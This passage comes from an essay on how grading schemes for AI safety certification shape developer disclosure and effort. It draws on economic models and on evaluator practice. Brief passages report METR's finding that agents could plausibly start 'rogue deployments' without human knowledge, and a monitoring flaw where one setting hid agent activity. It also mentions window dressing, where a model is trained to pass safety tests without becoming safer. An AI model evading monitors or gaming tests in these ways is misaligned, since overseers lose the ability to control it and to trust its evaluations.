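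The regulator also has to know how the test works, including, in the example, that three in seven unsafe models pass. An outsider could not have estimated this rate from the three AI reports that Reed and colleagues studied, because all three omitted details of the elicitation. A regulator that wrongly assumed the test was accurate would approve everything that passed, and a developer could exploit this by passing all 100 models.

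A more suspicious regulator would assume that the developer had made the test as weak as it could without being caught. Escudé studies this case, with a developer that tests in private but can obtain a certificate only if its findings show at least a minimum chance that the model is safe. If the regulator expected much stronger findings than the minimum, the developer could secretly weaken the test and still get the certificate. The regulator therefore assumes that the findings only just met the minimum, and in equilibrium this is correct.

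In the example with 30 safe models, a certificate that requires a 50% chance of safety leads to 60 approvals, half of them unsafe. If the certificate requires 80%, the regulator approves about 38 models, a fifth of them unsafe. If it requires certainty, the regulator approves only the 30 safe models. Adding a 50% certificate to the one that requires certainty would bring back the 60 approvals, because the developer would switch to the weaker test. The regulator can thus learn more from one strict cutoff than from two cutoffs if one of them is lenient. These results assume that testing is free and can establish with certainty whether a model is safe. No current AI test can prove that a model is safe, so requiring certainty would in practice block every model.

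Finally, the developer in the example knows that the regulator expects 30% of models to be safe. AI companies have no such figure, since there are few frontier models and each new one differs from the last. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is, although the judge does. If the regulator thought that only 20% of models were safe, a pass on the original test would raise that to 37%, and the regulator would reject every model. To be sure of persuading such a regulator, the developer would need a test that passes no more than a quarter of unsafe models. A developer that is unsure what the regulator believes therefore has a reason to choose a more informative test.

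The AI record does not show that companies choose their cutoffs to persuade regulators, and some of their decisions suggest otherwise. The developer in the example gives doubtful models the favourable label, but OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the stricter one, High. Still, OpenAI wrote the definition of High itself. A regulator that receives only the label needs to know how often the company's tests would give a dangerous model the same label.

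## Voluntary testing and the interests of the certifier

When developers can choose whether to have a model graded, some decline because an exact grade would not improve their reputation enough to be worth the trouble. A certifier can attract some of them with a coarser grade, and the public may learn more as a result. But a certifier may prefer coarse grades because they bring in more fees or keep developers cooperative, and the public can learn very little from such grades.

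### How a coarser grade can tell the public more

In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) analyse a certifier that wants the public to estimate quality as accurately as possible. Each applicant knows its own quality and wants the public's estimate of it to be high. Applying takes time and effort worth a fixed amount, c, measured in the same units as the public's estimate.

Suppose safeguard scores run from 0 to 1, all scores are equally likely, and c is 0.4. A developer then applies only if the grade would raise the public's estimate of its safeguards by at least 0.4.

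If the certifier publishes exact scores, developers below some score x stay out, and the public assumes they average x/2. A developer that scores exactly x gains x − x/2 by applying. It is indifferent when this gain equals c, so x = 2c. When c = 0.4, only developers above 0.8 apply. A developer that scores 0.6 stays out because an exact grade would raise the public's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, a gain of only 0.2. All the public's error comes from the developers that stay out. The expected loss, or mean squared error, is the integral of (q − c)² from 0 to 2c, which is (2/3)c³.

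With a pass-fail grade and a cutoff at 0.5, the public's estimate is 0.75 for developers that pass and 0.25 for the rest. The difference of 0.5 is more than the cost, so every developer that can pass applies, including the one at 0.6. The expected loss is 1/48 for any cost up to 0.5.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, which gives exact grades to the best applicants and a shared "pass" to those in the middle. Exact grades still start at 2c, and the pass band runs from c to 2c. A pass raises the public's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, which just covers the cost. The pass band splits the group that exact grading left ungraded in half. Halving the width of a group cuts its mean squared error to a quarter, so the expected loss falls to c³/6.

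| Scheme | Expected loss | Loss at c = 0.2 | Loss at c = 0.4 | Who applies at c = 0.4 | Variance kept at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | (2/3)c³ | 0.005 | 0.043 | Scores above 0.8 | 49% |
| Pass-fail | 1/48 | 0.021 | 0.021 | Scores above 0.5 | 75% |
| Honors | c³/6 | 0.001 | 0.011 | Scores above 0.4 | 87% |

Pass-fail grading starts to outperform exact grading when (2/3)c³ reaches 1/48, at a cost c of about 0.315. At lower costs, exact grading does better because enough developers apply for exact grades to make up for those that don't. The honors scheme outperforms both at any cost below 0.5.

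Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when applying is voluntary and costly, the best grading scheme is always either pass-fail or honors, never exact grading. Which of the two is better depends on which scores are common. If low scores are much more common than high ones, pass-fail can be better at high costs, because an honors grade takes the best developers out of the pass group and makes a pass less attractive to everyone else. If high scores are more common, exact grading may attract nobody at all. In their example, this happens once the cost exceeds a third of the scale, while pass-fail can still attract applicants at costs of up to two thirds.

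Several grades can help when the public already trusts some developers more than others. A basic pass might greatly improve an unknown company's reputation but do nothing for that of a trusted one, which would apply only for a higher grade.

These results treat errors of the same size as equally bad anywhere on the scale, which is a serious limitation for hazard scores. Only developers with low hazard scores would apply, so an honors scheme would give the safest models exact scores, those in the middle a shared label, and the most dangerous no grade. The average error could be small even though the regulator would know least about the most dangerous models.

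The certifier also has to keep the exact scores private. A developer that scores 0.45 will not apply for a pass if it expects its score to become public later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

Reducing the cost of applying can lower the loss more than coarsening the grades does. If c falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss from exact grading drops to 0.005, half the loss of the honors scheme when c is 0.4. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a company liaison to reduce the work of outside assessments. A regulator could also pay for some of the testing.

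### Voluntary and mandatory labels

If coarse grades exist to attract applicants, they should be less common where labels are mandatory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked this with environmental labels from OECD countries. Of the 174 voluntary labels for which they found grading data, only 5 gave exact grades or had more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives their energy use and expected running cost.

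Five mandatory labels are a small sample, and governments may have had other reasons to choose detailed ones. But the evidence does not fit well with the main alternative explanation, that people find exact figures too hard to use. Product review websites, which don't need a manufacturer's permission, usually publish detailed ratings. A 2005 law directed the US Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures on the EnergyGuide label with stars. The commission reviewed the research, ran its own tests and concluded that consumers learned most from exact information about energy costs.

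This argument for bands is much weaker if a law requires every AI developer to report its scores, because a coarse grade then cannot get more developers to report. The argument still applies in part, because a law may require a report without requiring thorough tests or access for outsiders.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews US laws and bills up to October 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California will let evaluators apply for official recognition, but does not require any developer to hire one. Connecticut has a voluntary pilot in which companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. A bill in Congress would require assessments by licensed evaluators every six months.

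According to Charnock and colleagues, the Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, whose requirements include publishing a safety framework. An auditor could confirm compliance even if the developer's tests were shallow. The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, but signing is voluntary.

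The participation argument still applies to whatever the law leaves optional, such as an extra month of red-teaming, interviews with staff or tests of unreleased versions. A developer might refuse a deeper test if it had to publish the exact result, but agree if the public would see only a band. Lawmakers could instead make the deeper test compulsory or make refusal less attractive. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators issue a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a developer cannot get a better result by withholding information.

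### Detail traded for participation

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what an evaluator may give up to get companies to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored those models. In return, each company could redact or anonymise its private information, and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of that information. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

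The public therefore got one main finding for all four companies. METR concluded that their AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. As with a shared pass, readers could not tell from this finding which company was the safest and which the least safe.

Companies could withdraw silently, so readers could not distinguish a company that had withdrawn from one that METR had never approached. This made staying out less damaging than in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model. It is also unclear whether all these concessions were necessary, since nobody knows how many companies would have accepted stricter terms.

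### Certifiers that sell their grades

A profit-maximizing certifier has a different reason to be vague. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, shows that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain that this standard is so low that all but the very worst applicants pass.

In the earlier example, suppose applying takes no effort but the certifier charges a fee, and developers would pay up to x to raise the public's estimate of them by x. If the certifier sets a pass-fail cutoff at p, developers that pass average (1 + p)/2 and the others average p/2. The difference is always 0.5, so the certifier can charge nearly that much at any cutoff, and it earns the most by passing as many developers as it can.

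With exact grades, the fee f has the same effect as the earlier application cost, so only developers above 2f pay. The certifier earns an average of f(1 − 2f) per developer, which is highest when f = 0.25.

| Certifier's scheme | Fee | Developers that pay | Average revenue per developer | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 88% |
| Pass-fail, cutoff at 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
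| Pass-fail, cutoff at 0.01 | 0.50 | 99% | 0.495 | 3% |

The certifier earns about four times as much from the last scheme as from exact grading, but the public learns almost nothing from it. Developers still pay for the label because the public would take an unlabelled developer for one of the worst 1%. The number of applicants is therefore a poor guide to how informative a scheme is, and a regulator should ask what share of them would fail.

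A certifier can also profit from a noisy grade. Bertomeu and colleagues find that when readers make large errors in interpreting certificates, a certifier can charge a very high fee and still have every firm apply.

However, coarse grades do not prove that a certifier is greedy or corrupt. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), sellers choose the quality of their products, and a profit-seeking certifier leads them to improve it, though not as much as full information would. The certifier can achieve this with anything from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) adds the possibility of bribes and finds that some noise in the grades can help keep a certifier honest by making honest certification more attractive to the best producers.

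### Credit ratings and competition

Credit-rating agencies have a similar business. They estimate how likely borrowers are to default, usually for a fee from the borrower, and sort a continuous range of probabilities into about two dozen ratings. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, in *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, argue that agencies choose coarse ratings to earn more fees, but that these ratings sometimes benefit the economy too.

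In the model, good firms deserve loans, bad firms do not, and intermediate firms deserve them only if they make an extra effort that lenders cannot see. Suppose a project costs $100 and returns $150 if it succeeds. Good firms succeed 95% of the time. Intermediate firms succeed 60% of the time, or 80% if they make an effort that costs them $6. The agency's fee is small enough to ignore.

With precise ratings, lenders that expected the effort would ask an intermediate firm to repay $125. The firm would keep $25 if it succeeded, so the extra 20 percentage points would be worth only $5 to it, too little to justify the effort. Lenders, knowing this, would refuse the loan. Suppose instead that the agency gives one rating to equal numbers of good and intermediate firms. Lenders ask each to repay about $114, an intermediate firm keeps $36 if it succeeds, and the effort is worth about $7. The firm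 makes the effort and gets the loan. The good firms pay for this, since they would repay only $105 with a precise rating.

If the effort cost $8 instead, the agency would still collect more fees by combining the two groups. But the intermediate firms would no longer make the effort, and lenders would finance projects that lose money on average. The agency prefers a coarse rating in both cases, although the rating helps the economy in the first and harms it in the second. The same could be true of a label that groups moderately safe AI developers with the safest. It would encourage safety work only if it made that work more worthwhile for the moderately safe developers.

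Competition can make ratings more precise. A rival agency can offer good firms a precise rating that saves them from subsidising the others, and this offer is most profitable when there are few intermediate firms. Lizzeri likewise finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. According to Biswas and colleagues, more precise ratings are not always better, because intermediate firms may lose their loans and stop making an effort.

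Competition may have the opposite effect if readers do not distinguish between certifiers. A developer with a mediocre model would then choose the most lenient certifier, and strict ones would lose business. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the danger that an evaluator's income will compromise its work, and compares it to the position of credit-rating agencies before 2008. The paper's simulation of the effects did not match its hypothesis, but two runs are weak evidence either way.

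Biswas and colleagues distinguish coarse ratings, which are vague but correct on average, from inflated ones, which are too high. A regulator can allow for a coarse rating if it knows how wide the rating bands are, but it can correct an inflated one only if it knows how far the evaluator lowered its standards.

### How AI evaluators depend on developers

AI developers usually choose who tests their models. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of company answers collected by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and UK government institutes as testers it had worked with. Charnock and colleagues warn that if developers can commission reviews whenever they like, they may do so mainly when they expect good results. Favourable reviews would then be weaker evidence about the industry than they seemed.

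Some evaluators also take money from the companies they assess. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. That rules out direct payment for favorable results, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

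OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The contract terms it released treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An assessor that found a problem in such a model would therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish the evidence before the model is released.

Irregular's published tests of OpenAI's models show that evaluators can disagree with the company in public. But in the disagreements described earlier, Irregular's results made the models look less dangerous than OpenAI's own tests did, so they do not show how OpenAI would treat a report that made a model look more dangerous. METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment is better evidence of independence, because METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold.

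METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on other donors and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses a large amount of free computing on the companies' models, and it needs their permission to examine unreleased ones.

This dependence affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced the silent exit option and how hard it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It stood by those conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, although some earlier agreements had given them that right. METR disclosed these compromises, so readers can take them into account, but another evaluator might make the same ones without disclosing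 them.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that independent researchers who probe models without an agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Companies have recently begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitoring system, a flaw that someone without inside knowledge would probably have missed. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

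The heads of both companies have since promised outside evaluators employee-level access, and Anthropic has promised to make it ongoing. What evaluators may publish is a separate question. Charnock and colleagues expect this kind of access to produce much better assessments, but warn that voluntary reviews expose participating companies to embarrassment and lawsuits while protecting those that refuse. Kalkar and colleagues worry that developers will still decide which questions evaluators ask. They report that Anthropic has also partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation business, and that disputes over publishing findings have already begun.

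One proposed remedy is to stop developers from directly paying the evaluators that test them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The Forum represents developers, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators. Otherwise, the companies could still favour lenient ones.

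A fund would help an evaluator like METR less, because METR already refuses the companies' money but needs their permission to do its work. For that problem, Kalkar and colleagues propose an independent arbitrator that could order a developer to provide information. An evaluator with an enforceable right to return next year would have less reason to leave out details that might offend the company.

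## How bands change the effort spent on safety

A certifier's choice of grades affects both who applies and how much effort developers put into safety. A cutoff gives developers a target, and a well-placed one can get them to do more safety work than exact scores would. But a badly placed cutoff can lead strong developers to do less and weak ones to give up.

### What a pass mark does to effort

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026) analyses a certifier that can influence quality only through the ratings buyers see. To apply the model to AI, suppose each developer chooses the quality q of its safeguards. A developer of ability θ earns θ times the quality buyers think its safeguards have, minus a cost of q²/2. The higher a developer's ability, the more a good reputation is worth to it relative to the work of earning one.

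If the certifier publishes exact scores, the developer earns θq − q²/2 at quality q. One more unit of quality adds θ to these earnings and subtracts q, so the developer chooses q = θ.

If the certifier reports only whether q reaches a pass mark, m, a developer that passes gets no credit for doing more than m, and one that fails gets no credit at all. Buyers therefore expect quality m from developers that pass and zero from the rest. Passing earns a developer θm − m²/2, which is positive if θ is above m/2. Developers with θ above m/2 choose exactly m, and the others choose zero.

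Compared with exact scores, the pass mark makes developers with abilities between m/2 and m work harder. Those above m work less, and those below m/2 give up. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) reports that eBay sellers also aimed to just reach a threshold once the site made it clearer.

The overall effect depends on how many developers of each kind there are. The next table shows the pass mark that produces the highest average quality in each of four invented groups of developers.

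| Abilities in the group | Average quality, exact scores | Best pass mark | Average quality, pass-fail | Share that give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| From 0 to 1, mostly low (density 2(1 − θ)) | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.296 | 56% |
| From 0 to 1, mostly near the middle (triangular density) | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.544 | 33% |

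In the first group, a pass mark of 1 is just worth reaching even for the weakest developer, so every developer reaches it. The public gains and the developers lose. The weakest developer would have made a profit of 0.125 with exact scores but makes nothing with the pass mark. A pass mark of 0.5 would have had the opposite effect, because every developer would have dropped to 0.5.

In the second group, the same pass mark of 1 leaves the average unchanged because each loss in quality has a matching gain. For example, a developer of ability 0.3 gives up and its quality falls by 0.3, while one of ability 0.7 stretches to reach the mark and its quality rises by 0.3. More generally, with a pass mark of m, a developer of ability t that gives up loses as much quality as a developer of ability m − t gains. A standard therefore raises the average if the developers that stretch to reach it outnumber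 their weaker counterparts, as long as few others coast.

In the third group, a pass mark of 0.67 lowers the average because too many of the developers are weak. Those who give up lower it by 0.086 and those who coast lower it by another 0.012, while those who put in extra effort raise it by only 0.062.

Pass-fail labels lose no information about quality in this model, because every developer that passes has quality m and every developer that fails has quality zero. Two bands discarded a quarter or more of the variance in the earlier calculations, which assumed that developers did not react. But the labels lose no information only if developers hit the mark exactly, which is hard when tests are noisy.

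### How to stop strong developers from coasting

A certifier can prevent coasting by publishing exact scores above the pass mark and giving everything below it a single label, a scheme called lower censorship. Developers with abilities above m then choose q = θ, as they would with exact scores, and the rest behave as they would under pass-fail. In the fourth group, lower censorship with a cutoff of 0.77 raises average quality to 0.550, slightly higher than under the best pass-fail scheme.

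*Optimal quality certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) showed that lower censorship produces the highest average quality of any scheme without randomness if the distribution of ability has a single peak. Xiao adds that pass-fail does equally well if higher abilities are always more common than lower ones. The best standard is then so high that nobody would want to exceed it. For example, with the density 2θ, the best pass mark is about 1.15, while the most able developer would choose a quality of 1 under exact scores. Compared with exact scores, this pass mark raises average quality from 0.67 to 0.77, but a third of developers give up.

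If lower abilities are more common than higher ones, the certifier should set a standard that everyone will reach. With the costs assumed here, that standard is twice the lowest ability. For example, if the lowest ability in a group is 0.1, the certifier should set the standard at 0.2 and report exact scores above it.

These results assume that the certifier cares only about quality. Xiao finds that the best standard falls as the certifier gives more weight to developers' costs, and that exact scores become best as those costs come to count in full. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (2023), which studies how to hand out benefits by a pass-fail rule, finds that when investment becomes more expensive, the best cutoff falls, but more people still end up below it.

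Testing effort as well as results is another way to discourage coasting. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, point out that a strong applicant can pass a test of results with little effort. A test of effort requires the same work from everyone but doesn't guarantee the result, and nobody will work for a certificate if buyers think it is worthless.

Under their best pass-fail test, an applicant passes with either a high result or a lower minimum result plus a required amount of effort. For instance, a regulator might pass a developer whose model refuses 99% of harmful requests, or one whose model refuses 95% and has been through a thousand hours of red-teaming. This works only if the regulator can check the hours and the hours reflect serious work.

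### Randomised ratings

A certifier can also pass every developer that meets the standard and publish the exact scores of some of them, chosen at random, as in Xiao's version. This helps when developers of medium ability are scarce compared with weak and strong ones.

In one of Xiao's examples, developers' abilities range from 0.01 to 1, and low abilities are the most common. The best standard without randomness is 0.02. With randomness, the certifier can raise the standard to about 0.038 and still have every developer meet it. Buyers who see the exact score of a developer that barely passed value its quality at 0.038, but buyers who see only "pass" assume the average for that label, about 0.24. The weakest developers get only the "pass" label about one time in six, which is just often enough to make meeting the higher standard worthwhile for them.

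The chance that a developer's score is published falls as its quality rises towards 0.24, and increases above that. Improving therefore makes a weak developer more likely to share a label with better ones, and a strong developer more likely to have its score published. Both have more reason to work on safety, while developers in the middle have less.

Randomness raises average quality by only 0.37% in this example. The gain is 10.69% in a more extreme example, where about two-thirds of developers have abilities near the minimum and the rest are spread evenly. For many common distributions of ability, including the bell curve, randomness does not help at all. A regulator would have to know the distribution quite well to tell which case applied, and a mistake could easily lower average quality by more than 0.37%.

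Randomness is more promising if the regulator cares most about the weakest developers. Xiao shows that randomness can then help even with some distributions, such as the Pareto distribution, for which it would not raise the plain average.

### Rank and luck

Developers may care more about beating their rivals than about their absolute scores. In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) find that coarse grades often motivate students better than exact scores when the students care mainly about their rank in class.

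Suppose a strong developer scores 70 to 75 without extra effort and 75 to 85 with it, while a weak one scores 40 to 50 without and 50 to 60 with. If the certifier publishes exact scores, the strong developer always wins, so neither has a reason to work harder. If the certifier instead publishes only three grades, with cutoffs at 50 and 80, both have a reason to work harder. The strong developer needs extra effort to have a chance at the top grade. With extra effort, the weak one can reach the middle grade, where it ties with the strong one whenever that developer scores below 80.

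The top grade has to be hard to get, or the strong developer would put in little effort. Dubey and Geanakoplos find that when students' abilities differ widely, the best scheme with fixed cutoffs is always coarse and gives out fewer top grades than there are top students. They also find that fixed cutoffs motivate students better than grading on a curve if the students' scores are independent. Scores for AI safeguards may not be independent, since one new attack method can lower several companies' scores at once.

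Saeedi and Shourideh (2026), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, find that when developers' results partly reflect luck, the best rating scheme depends on how effort changes the odds of each score. If effort makes higher scores more likely across the whole range, publishing exact scores produces the most effort, and merging scores into bands weakens the reward for it. But much safety work may not meet this condition, because it is meant to prevent rare, serious failures and may do little for a model's best results.

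Suppose a developer's safeguards can score 0, 50 or 100. Extra care changes the chances of these scores from 30%, 40% and 30% to 10%, 80% and 10%. The average score is 50 either way, so disclosing exact scores gives a developer concerned with its average reputation no reason to take extra care.

If the certifier reports 0 exactly but gives 50 and 100 the same label, buyers who expect developers to take care will value that label at about 56. A careful developer gets the label 90% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time, so care raises the expected reputation from 39 to 50. If the certifier instead merges 0 and 50, care lowers the expected reputation from 61 to 50.

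Saeedi and Shourideh call the better of these two schemes upper censorship, which is best when effort makes extreme scores less likely. Lower censorship is best when effort makes extreme scores more likely, as with risky research that may produce a breakthrough or a failure.

They also consider "window dressing", which raises a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. An AI developer could do this by training its model to refuse requests that resemble the test questions. Under their conditions, the best scheme merges scores at one end of the scale, even if real effort raises scores in the ordinary way. The choice of end depends partly on whether high scores are better evidence of real work or of window dressing.

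### The price of a boundary

A developer may also spend money to prove that its model is safe without making it any safer. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) assumes that quality is fixed and that people spend money only to get a better label, so each boundary between labels has a cost.

Suppose quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer's payoff rises by one unit when others think its quality is one unit higher, and falls by 2 − x for each unit of effort. With one boundary at 0.5, developers with the lower label have an average quality of 0.25 and those with the higher label average 0.75, so the higher label adds 0.5 to a developer's payoff. To stop developers just below the boundary from claiming it, the certifier has to require enough effort to cancel that gain. Each unit of effort lowers their payoff by 1.5, so a third of a unit is enough.

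Every developer above the boundary then has to make the same ⅓ unit of effort, at an average cost of 1.25 per unit. These developers make up half the group, so the effort costs 0.5 × ⅓ × 1.25, or about 0.21 per developer across the whole group. In general, the cost of the effort required by a boundary is the jump in benefit across it multiplied by what Whitmeyer calls "mimicry pressure". This is the cost of one unit of effort for everyone above the boundary, divided by the cost of that unit for a developer right at the boundary.

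Exact certification in this example takes about 0.40 units of effort per developer. Giving the lowest 10% of the scale a single label saves 0.038 units and adds only 0.00008 to the mean squared error of the public's estimates. Doing the same for the lowest 20% saves 0.075 units and adds about 0.0007. Doubling the merged range therefore roughly doubles the saving but multiplies the added error by eight. So however much the certifier values accuracy compared with effort, it should merge some small range at the bottom.

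Merging the lowest scores into one band saves the most effort, because a boundary near the bottom adds to the effort of every developer above it. Almost no developers are above the top boundaries, so merging the best scores saves very little.

Whitmeyer shows that the certifier should again use lower censorship, merging scores only at the bottom, if mimicry pressure falls quickly at first and then more slowly as quality rises, more information never makes the reader's decisions worse, and a better reputation brings no increasing returns.

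In other cases, every optimal scheme has a finite number of categories. This is true if splitting any small enough group does more harm than the extra detail is worth. For example, if this applies to every group that spans less than a tenth of the developers, an optimal scheme has at most 21 categories.

These costs come from signalling effort, which may not improve safety. For instance, a developer might hire consultants to write longer reports. But if developers cross the lowest boundary by fixing their safeguards, removing that boundary saves money that the regulator would want them to spend. The regulator therefore needs to find out what developers do to cross a boundary before deciding to remove it.

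### When a minimum standard makes products less safe

Cutoffs can also affect how companies divide safety work between them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The builder first chooses a safety level, b, at a cost of b². The specialist can then raise it to a final level, s, at a further cost of (s − b)². The finished product earns revenue equal to s, which the companies share.

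If the builder and the specialist split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, the builder chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the builder now knows that the specialist must reach it even without help. The builder can therefore spend nothing on safety and still receive half of 0.49, which raises its profit to 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work and makes a profit of about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

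A lower minimum can reduce safety more. With an equal split, the builder spends nothing on safety at any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce final safety to 0.38. Below 0.375, the builder ignores the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum reduces safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, and their simulations suggest that the range of harmful minimums is wider when the builder's share is larger.

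Publishing exact scores for the finished product would not prevent this, because revenue in the model already depends on the product's actual safety. The regulator has to set a minimum for the builder too. With minimums of 0.5 for the builder and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to make this deal without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

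The model leaves out liability, reputation and competition between builders, any of which could also lead a builder to spend on safety. The model is still a good reason to be careful with a pass-fail label that applies only to finished products, especially if most already pass.

### How well these models fit AI

Most of these models have one kind of effort and one score, but AI developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, protect it from theft or test it more thoroughly. A cutoff for one of these activities may draw staff and money away from the others. Saeedi and Shourideh allow for two kinds of effort, but a regulator would still need to know how each kind affects the score.

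With hazard scores, a developer would like its model to score just below the cutoff, because customers pay for the ability being scored. If the model is far above the cutoff, the developer will probably accept the stricter label. This differs from giving up in Xiao's model, because a label such as OpenAI's High requires safeguards, so the developer cannot respond by providing no protection.

The small number of developers also makes it hard to choose the best cutoff, which depends on how ability is distributed. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety policies. Suppose there are three developers, with abilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Exact scores give an average quality of 0.6. A pass mark of 1.2 raises the average to 0.8, although the weakest developer gives up. But if the middle developer's ability is really 0.55, that developer also gives up and the average halves to 0.4.

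Contest models suit small groups better, but they still need assumptions about how ability is distributed. In *Optimal grading contests* (Goel, 2022), the scheme that produces the most effort always identifies the best performer and may group some or all of the others. Under some conditions, it needs no more than three grades. Applying this scheme to AI would mean publicly naming the safest developer. METR avoided such comparisons in its joint report on four companies, partly to keep them willing to take part.

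A regulator may also care more about the worst cases than about average quality. In the group with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, exact scores and a pass mark of 1 give the same average quality. But if harm equals the square of the gap between a developer's quality and 1, average harm is 0.33 with exact scores and 0.5 with the pass mark, because half the developers have given up. The pass mark looks much better if the regulator can keep every failing model off the market, because developers who give up then have nothing to sell.

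Like the honors scheme, lower censorship gives the least detail about the worst developers. In Xiao's model this does no harm, because every developer below the standard has a quality of zero. In practice, some will have narrowly missed the standard because of a noisy test or a failed fix, and others will have hardly any protection. An official deciding which of them to inspect first needs their exact scores. Upper censorship would provide those scores, and may also better encourage safety work that mainly prevents serious failures.

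## Clustering just past the cutoff in certified markets and in AI

If a pass mark gives companies a target, as the models of effort predict, many products should score exactly at the mark or slightly past it. Economists have found this pattern in refrigerators, office buildings, cars and packaged food. Companies often improved their products to reach the cutoff, but few went much further, and some of the improvement had little to do with what the label was meant to encourage. AI developers also face cutoffs, but there are so few advanced models, and outsiders know so few of their exact scores, that the same methods could easily miss a similar pattern.

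### Measuring bunching

A peak in the scores at a cutoff is weak evidence by itself, because many products might have scored there anyway. Researchers therefore estimate how many products would have had each score without the cutoff. They usually set aside the scores near the cutoff, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend it across the gap. The number of products above the curve on the favoured side is the excess mass, and the shortfall on the other side is the missing mass.

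In an invented example, several hundred products take a safeguard test with a pass mark of 80.

| Score | Products expected without a cutoff | Products observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 22 | 20 | −2 |
| 77 | 21 | 15 | −6 |
| 78 | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| 79 | 19 | 3 | −16 |
| 80 | 18 | 46 | +28 |
| 81 | 17 | 25 | +8 |
| 82 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

There are 36 more products than expected at scores of 80 and 81, and 36 fewer between 76 and 79. The simplest explanation is that 36 companies improved their products just enough to pass. Those products would be 44% of the 82 expected between 76 and 79, and their scores would have risen by 74 points in total, or about 2 points each.

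Suppose instead that the excess was 60 while the shortage below the cutoff was still 36. The makers of the other 24 products may have entered the market because of the label, or they may have settled for 80 when they would otherwise have reached 85. If all 24 settled for 80, they lost 120 points in total, more than the other 36 gained. A large excess at the cutoff can therefore occur alongside a fall in average quality, so researchers need to look for missing products above the cutoff as well as below it.

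The method also assumes that scores would have been spread smoothly without the cutoff. One check is to look for a jump at an arbitrary score where no label changes. A better check is to see whether the cluster moves when the cutoff does. Even then, the scores may be false, as with misreported Irish home-energy ratings. Counting products at each score cannot distinguish a real improvement from a false report.

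### Refrigerators that just earn the star

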